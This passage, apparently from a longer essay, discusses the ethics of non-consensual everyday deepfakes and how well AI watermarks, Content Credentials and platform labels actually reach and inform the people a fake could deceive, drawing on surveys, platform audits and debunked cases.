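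Something "less wrongful" can still be unacceptable. Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, surveyed 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves, made without their consent. The 18 scenarios included sexual fakes and fakes of the respondent playing a sport or saying something. Respondents strongly opposed making such fakes and opposed sharing them even more, especially if they were sexual. Some were more tolerant of people who merely sought them out.

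This lends some support to the view that making a picture can wrong the person in it. But Brigham and colleagues didn't vary consent or labelling, so their results can't show whether people would have minded less if they had given permission or if the fake had been labelled. The two surveys are compatible, since people can dislike the idea of somebody faking a video of them and still think a labelled fake is a minor offence.

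No survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied content, consent, purpose and labelling together for ordinary pictures. Women in Bangladesh who took part in a January 2026 study rarely considered deepfakes entertainment and described them as inherently dangerous and easily weaponised. A service should therefore be cautious about assuming that people everywhere will take a joke picture as a joke, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of labelling or consent.

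Stated attitudes have other limits. A respondent judging a described fake already knows it is fake, but a husband with the sofa picture on his phone does not. Respondents also judge content while knowing little of its history. A baby isn't defamatory the way drug use is, so a survey that sorts fakes by content would probably put the partner-and-baby picture among the milder ones, even though it could end a marriage. People may also answer differently as targets than as users. Someone who objects to strangers editing her face may still want to put her brother's face on a birthday card without asking him.

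Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle the moral question, because this particular widow may not share the majority's view. Knowing what most people would object to would still help a service apply de Ruiter's test when it knows nothing about the person in the picture.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the philosophical accounts to four pictures on which they differ. The last column is for the view that a fake is wrong only if it deceives someone.

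| Picture | De Ruiter | Rini and Cohen | Kirkpatrick | Deception only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented family that the user never shows anyone | Wrong if the acquaintance would object, though less clearly than a sexual fake | No forced denial, because nobody asks about it | Probably wrong without permission | Not wrong |
| A friend made to look drunk, posted with a clear "AI joke" label | Wrong if the friend would object | Harmful if the friend has to respond | Probably wrong without permission | Not wrong as a deception |
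| A colleague shown receiving a bravery medal | Depends on the colleague, and on whether viewers believe it | Harmful if the colleague has to disown it | Probably wrong without permission | Wrong only if someone passes it off as real |
| A fake chat with Daniel's name and no face | Outside the right to digital self-representation | Harmful if Daniel has to deny it | Possibly wrong, as a misuse of his identity | Wrong if someone passes it off as real |

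Private pictures are the best test of whether making a picture is wrong in itself. De Ruiter says that a pornographic deepfake wrongs its target even if nobody else sees it, but elsewhere allows that people may mind certain depictions only "in footage shared with others". *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?* examines a medical use, therapy in which a survivor of sexual violence faces a deepfake of the perpetrator, or a mourner faces one of the person who died. Under EU law the deepfake counts as personal data, but that doesn't automatically entitle the person shown to object to its use in therapy. A perpetrator may well object, but few people would think his objection should outweigh the patient's recovery.

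If making a picture of someone against their wishes is a wrong, other interests can outweigh it. The wrong seems slight when the picture is ordinary and stays on a laptop. The more practical worry is that the file may not stay there. That possibility is a reason to consider how the picture is likely to be used, but it doesn't prove that making it was wrong.

The labelled joke about the drunk friend is different, because her colleagues can all read the label and still laugh at her. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that fact-checks of fake videos made viewers less likely to believe them but didn't repair the politicians' reputations, although the ill feeling had mostly faded by the end of the week. So even an honestly labelled picture can leave the person worse off. But much of the wrong in the joke is the ridicule, which a cartoon would also involve. A rule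 against harassment addresses the ridicule more directly than a rule about deception, and it leaves room for jokes about a prime minister, which a blanket consent rule does not.

A fabricated picture of a colleague with a bravery medal doesn't insult her, and many people would be lenient about it. But she still has to either tell everyone who congratulates her that it never happened or take credit for it. If she stays silent and the truth comes out, she will look like the liar. Softer light in a portrait and an invented act of courage are both flattering, but most people would welcome only the first. Asking whether she would object is therefore a better test here than asking whether the picture flatters her.

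De Ruiter's argument about embodiment doesn't apply to the fake chat, but de Ruiter also discusses an idea that does, which the researchers Nicholas Diakopoulos and Deborah Johnson call "persona plagiarism." The forger reverses ordinary plagiarism by crediting Daniel with words he never wrote. This explains why a label helps more with the chat than with the drunk friend. Once everyone can see that Daniel didn't write the messages, nobody is attributing them to him, although he may still dislike seeing his name next to a theft.

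## Whether a mark reaches the people deceived

A label on the confession chat can protect Daniel only if his manager sees it. Suppose the forger makes the image of the chat with ChatGPT, which adds Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark, both invisible. The forger emails the image to the manager, who forwards it to the personnel department, where somebody prints it for Daniel's file. If Daniel sues over his dismissal, a judge may see the printout.

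### From the generator to the courtroom

The metadata can disappear as soon as the forger saves the picture. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept a video's Content Credentials, but the browser's "Save as" command removed them. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, got a similar result when it saved an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform. Both tests used videos, and ChatGPT's pictures may behave differently, but the tests show that people can lose the metadata without trying to.

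A screenshot removes all the metadata, because the phone creates a new file that contains only what was on the screen. A careful recipient might ask for the original of most pictures, but people expect a chat to arrive as a screenshot. Managers usually receive real conversations this way, without Content Credentials, so a fake one without them looks normal.

Messaging apps often compress photos to save data, which also creates a new file. Wu and colleagues write that this re-encoding can strip a manifest, as can file conversion and screen capture. Email attachments usually arrive unchanged, so if a forger attached the original download to an anonymous email, the metadata would arrive intact, though the manager would still need a program that displays it.

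The watermark is more likely to survive, since a screenshot copies the pixels that contain it. But researchers have shown that people can remove invisible watermarks. Most forgers probably won't bother, because they can rely on the recipient not to look for one.

| Step | Content Credentials | Invisible watermark | What the manager would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Depends on how the user saves the file | Present | Nothing yet |
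| Screenshot | Gone | Usually still there | Run the right detector |
| Messaging app | Often gone | Usually still there | Run the right detector |
| Email attachment | Usually intact if the file had them | Present | Open the file in a program that reads credentials, or run the right detector |
| Printout | Gone | Uncertain, even after a good scan | Ask for the file |
| Courtroom | Available only if somebody kept the original file | Available if somebody kept a digital copy | Have an expert examine the file and the sender's devices |

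A court has the best chance of recovering the marks, because it may be able to order people to hand over files and phones. But by then Daniel has lost his job. And if the only surviving copy is a printout, his lawyer has to find other evidence, as Melissa Sims's side did with phone company records.

Each detector can read only certain marks, so it matters which one people use. NewsGuard gave Google's chatbot Gemini five pictures from Nano Banana Pro after removing their visible watermarks, and Gemini recognised all five as AI-generated. It did poorly with videos from Sora. In the same series of tests, ChatGPT missed 92% of the Sora videos, even though OpenAI made both products. Grok treated one Sora video as authentic footage from "Sora News", a news programme that doesn't exist. A manager who pastes a suspicious chat into whichever chatbot is open may get a confident wrong answer.

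This has improved since OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, but a manager who doesn't know where a chat came from may still have to try both OpenAI's checking page and Gemini. Neither will help if the forger's generator adds no watermark that either can read. Programs that estimate whether a picture looks synthetic don't need a watermark, but the three that Rob D'Ovidio tried disagreed widely about a single photo.

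Someone also has to think of checking. The Atlantic's reporter found SynthID quite effective on pictures from Google's models but doubted that most people would run every image they see through a detector. Suppose the watermark survives the trip nine times in ten, one manager in twenty thinks to check, and half of those who check choose a detector that can read it. The chance that the mark exposes the chat is

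0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 2%

A watermark that always survived would raise the share of managers it reaches only to 2.5%, whereas doubling the share who check would double it. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example, where refusing every request for a fake chat prevented three forgeries in ten. But marks would have to reach far more managers to do as much good as those refusals. The obvious remedy is for email programs and phones to check incoming pictures automatically and display the result, so that nobody has to suspect anything first.

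### What platforms do with marked files

Social media platforms could do this automatic checking for public posts, and several have promised to. Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credentials or gave users no way to see them. Only YouTube displayed any notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it.

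That test used a single clip. In October 2025 Indicator published a larger test, of 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label output from their own generators.

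Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved. Luke's former schoolmate posted her invented family on Instagram, so even if she used a service that marks its pictures, her followers might well have seen no label.

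Most of the failures seem to come from mismatched formats. According to IPTC, OpenAI and Google put the information in a C2PA manifest, whereas Meta puts it in an older type of photo metadata. LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not the older metadata, and Instagram appeared to do the reverse. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex version of the manifest. LinkedIn and Pinterest tied because each recognised the output of two of the three companies, or about 67% of the test files if each company's tools made an equal share.

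These problems look fairly easy to fix, at least compared with guessing what a user intends. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, so a platform can label AI content when the formats match. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both formats. The audit predates OpenAI's move to SynthID and the start of the EU's marking duty in August, so repeating it might produce better results.

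But Indicator uploaded files that were supposed to carry marks. A forger who posts a screenshot gives the platform no metadata to read, so the platform would have to look for a watermark. Even a perfect labelling system on Instagram would not label the chat in the manager's inbox or the sofa picture on a husband's phone.

### A senator in hospital and a collapsing bridge

In early July 2026, a picture that appeared to show the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, distressed and wrapped in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. He had gone to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had hardly appeared in public since, so people were already speculating about his health. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture and debunked it within days. Сизов (2026) notes in *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла*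 that the watermark had survived a series of screenshots on several platforms.

This is the best recorded example of a watermark working as designed, and the content was close to mundane. But the success depended on McConnell's fame. If somebody sent a similar picture of Daniel to his manager to suggest that he was hiding a serious illness, nobody would look for the watermark in it.

Fact-checkers can also search for better copies. In September 2026, a fake photo showed the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Photo Of Merz And Epstein* (2026) reported a Google watermark in the earliest versions. Those versions also had case and document numbers that matched nothing in the US Justice Department's Epstein files.

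After the debunking, a new photo of McConnell came out on 12 July, and social media users claimed that it was AI-generated or dated from a hospital stay in 2023. McCullough (2026) reported in *No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023* that forensic experts found no evidence of AI and that no earlier copy had surfaced. The watermark had exposed the earlier fake in days, but no equally simple test could show that the new photo was genuine.

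In a worse case in China the same year, a video posted on 26 April, just before the May Day holiday, appeared to show the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon breaking where it meets the boarding platform, with tourists running and several falling. The caption advised people to stay at home for safety. According to a police account in 视界网's *网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026), some travellers panicked, and many people phoned the attraction to ask whether the bridge had collapsed. The police said a user surnamed Ma had made the video with AI to gain followers.

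Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reported that the police took "criminal compulsory measures" against Ma, a term that covers both custody and release on bail. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Zhangjiajie Glass Bridge Collapse Causes Public Panic* (2026) says the police detained the creator, but its summary is AI-generated. None of these accounts mentions an AI label on the video, so the case isn't evidence that viewers ignored one. The police held Ma responsible for a false claim and the alarm it caused, but only after the panic.

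Two other bridge videos are better evidence about labels. In July 2026 a video showed a bus hanging from the Nansha Bridge in southern China and a small truck falling onto it. A watermark in the bottom right corner showed that Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, had made it. The video still drew enough attention for newspapers to debunk it, as 新京报's *公交车从南沙大桥上冲出”系AI生成的假视频* (2026) reported. An earlier glass-bridge video, from 2025, came from a self-described AI creator who had put a disclaimer in its description. Schenk (2025) still had to explain, in *AI Video Shows Glass Bridge Collapsing After Woman Falls And Drops Rock*, that it wasn't real. A description is lost when someone copies only the video, and a small watermark in a corner is easy to miss or crop off.

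None of the bridge videos is a mundane fabrication, since they don't depict an identifiable person. A closer case on the police list is that of a user surnamed Wang, who received an administrative penalty for faking screenshots of posts in which an entertainer complained and announced that a performance was cancelled. Anyone who doubted those posts could have looked at the entertainer's real account, which is quicker than using any watermark detector. The same check works for the politician's post, but not for Daniel's private messages, because there is no public page to compare them with.

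### Whether people believe a picture they know is fake

Suppose the manager does see a label. In research cited by The Washington Post, Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara found that labels were effective at informing people that content was fake. A label should do at least that, but the manager also has to stop suspecting Daniel.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested this second step in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. Most people still relied on the video when judging whether the person was guilty, including people who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake.

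This is uncomfortably close to Daniel's case, since the confession chat is also a fake confession. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have relied on the video partly because of how the task was framed. Somebody who watches a confession and then has to answer questions about guilt may assume that the video is supposed to matter, and usually has no other evidence. A real manager knows Daniel and can ask him, but may also wonder why anyone would bother to fake a confession by an innocent man.

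The wording of a label matters as well. "Made with AI" describes how a picture was made, and viewers have to work out for themselves whether its claim is false. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) compared labels calling headlines AI-generated with labels calling them false, using 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Calling a headline AI-generated made people consider it less accurate and less worth sharing, even when it was true, but the effect was only about a third as large as that of calling it false. If pictures work the same way, an AI label on the fake chat would raise some doubt but much less than a note saying "Daniel never wrote this", which no image service is in a position to write.

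Labels may also affect pictures that don't have them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this *The Implied Truth Effect* and measured it with news headlines. In one experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Some saw no warnings, while others saw warnings on most of the false headlines.

| False headlines | Share that participants would consider sharing |
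|---|---|
| Nobody saw any warnings | 29.8% |
| With a warning | 16.1% |
| Without a warning, when other headlines had one | 36.2% |

The warnings cut sharing of the marked headlines by nearly half and raised sharing of the unmarked ones by about a fifth. People apparently assumed that somebody had checked the stories without warnings. In a larger experiment with 5,271 people, the unmarked false headlines also seemed slightly more accurate to participants. The effect disappeared when the researchers added a "true" mark to some of the accurate headlines, presumably because an unmarked headline then no longer looked approved.

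The size of the effect could be quite different for images, because headlines aren't pictures and a fact-checker's warning is stronger than an AI label. But the conditions for the effect exist, since platforms label some AI pictures but miss most of them, and few users know how many they miss. A follower who has seen AI labels on other Instagram posts might reasonably but wrongly conclude that an unlabelled family portrait is a photograph. This is an argument against labelling a third of AI pictures while leaving users to assume that nearly all are labelled. It is a weaker argument against labelling itself, because better coverage would make that assumption more accurate.

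### What a missing mark proves

How much the manager can learn from a missing mark depends on how many fakes would have had one. Suppose the manager thinks the chat is as likely to be fake as real and checks it with every available detector. Suppose also that half of all fake chats would show a mark and that real ones never do. If the detectors find nothing, the chance that the chat is fake falls from 50% to about 33%:

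(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.33

If only one fake in ten would show a mark, the chance falls to just 47%:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

The second case is probably closer to the truth for chats, because a forger can easily make one without an image generator. So the manager can learn almost nothing from a clean result about whether Daniel wrote the messages. The result could also do harm if the manager notes in Daniel's file that the chat "passed" an AI check.

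As more generators add watermarks and more detectors read them, a missing mark will become better evidence that no major AI service made the picture, but it still won't be good evidence that the picture is true. The screenshot used against Cynthia Rehberg would have passed every check because both halves of it were real.

### Why edited photos are harder to label

When a mark is found, its meaning is clearest if AI made the whole picture, because the viewer then knows that no camera recorded any of it. The fake McConnell photo was entirely AI-made, so little was left to dispute once Snopes found the watermark.

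An edited photo is partly a record of something that happened. In the picture of the friend made to look drunk, the party, the dress and the people beside her are real, and only her eyes and cheeks were altered. The notice "edited with AI" is accurate, but her employer can't tell from it whether the edit made her look drunk or removed a stranger from the background, and could guess wrong either way.

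AI marks and detectors already cast doubt on honest pictures. In December 2026, people took an AI watermark on a photo of the congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father as a sign that the picture was artificial. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explains that the photo was real and had the mark because parts of it were altered to protect the family's privacy. In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector described five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Part of the problem is that "made or edited" covers everything from an invented meeting to a blurred number plate.

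The EU's guidelines exempt minor colour corrections from marking to limit such confusion. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes what people will believe. The mourner's smile takes up a tiny part of the funeral photo, while replacing a grey sky behind her would change half the picture without misrepresenting her grief. If services marked every edit, marks would appear on so many ordinary photos that people might stop paying attention to them, but marking only large edits could leave the smile unmarked.

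A more useful label would tell viewers what changed. Content Credentials can include a thumbnail of the unedited picture, so a viewer could compare the two faces. Luke and the reporter who exposed the paparazzi edits used the same kind of comparison to show what was false, although they had to find the originals themselves. But a screenshot removes the thumbnail along with the rest of the metadata, and a watermark usually has no room for one.

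Showing the original also defeats some legitimate edits. Khanna's family had altered the photo to hide something, and an attached original would have revealed it. A service could let users leave the original out, but the person who made the friend look drunk would leave it out too.
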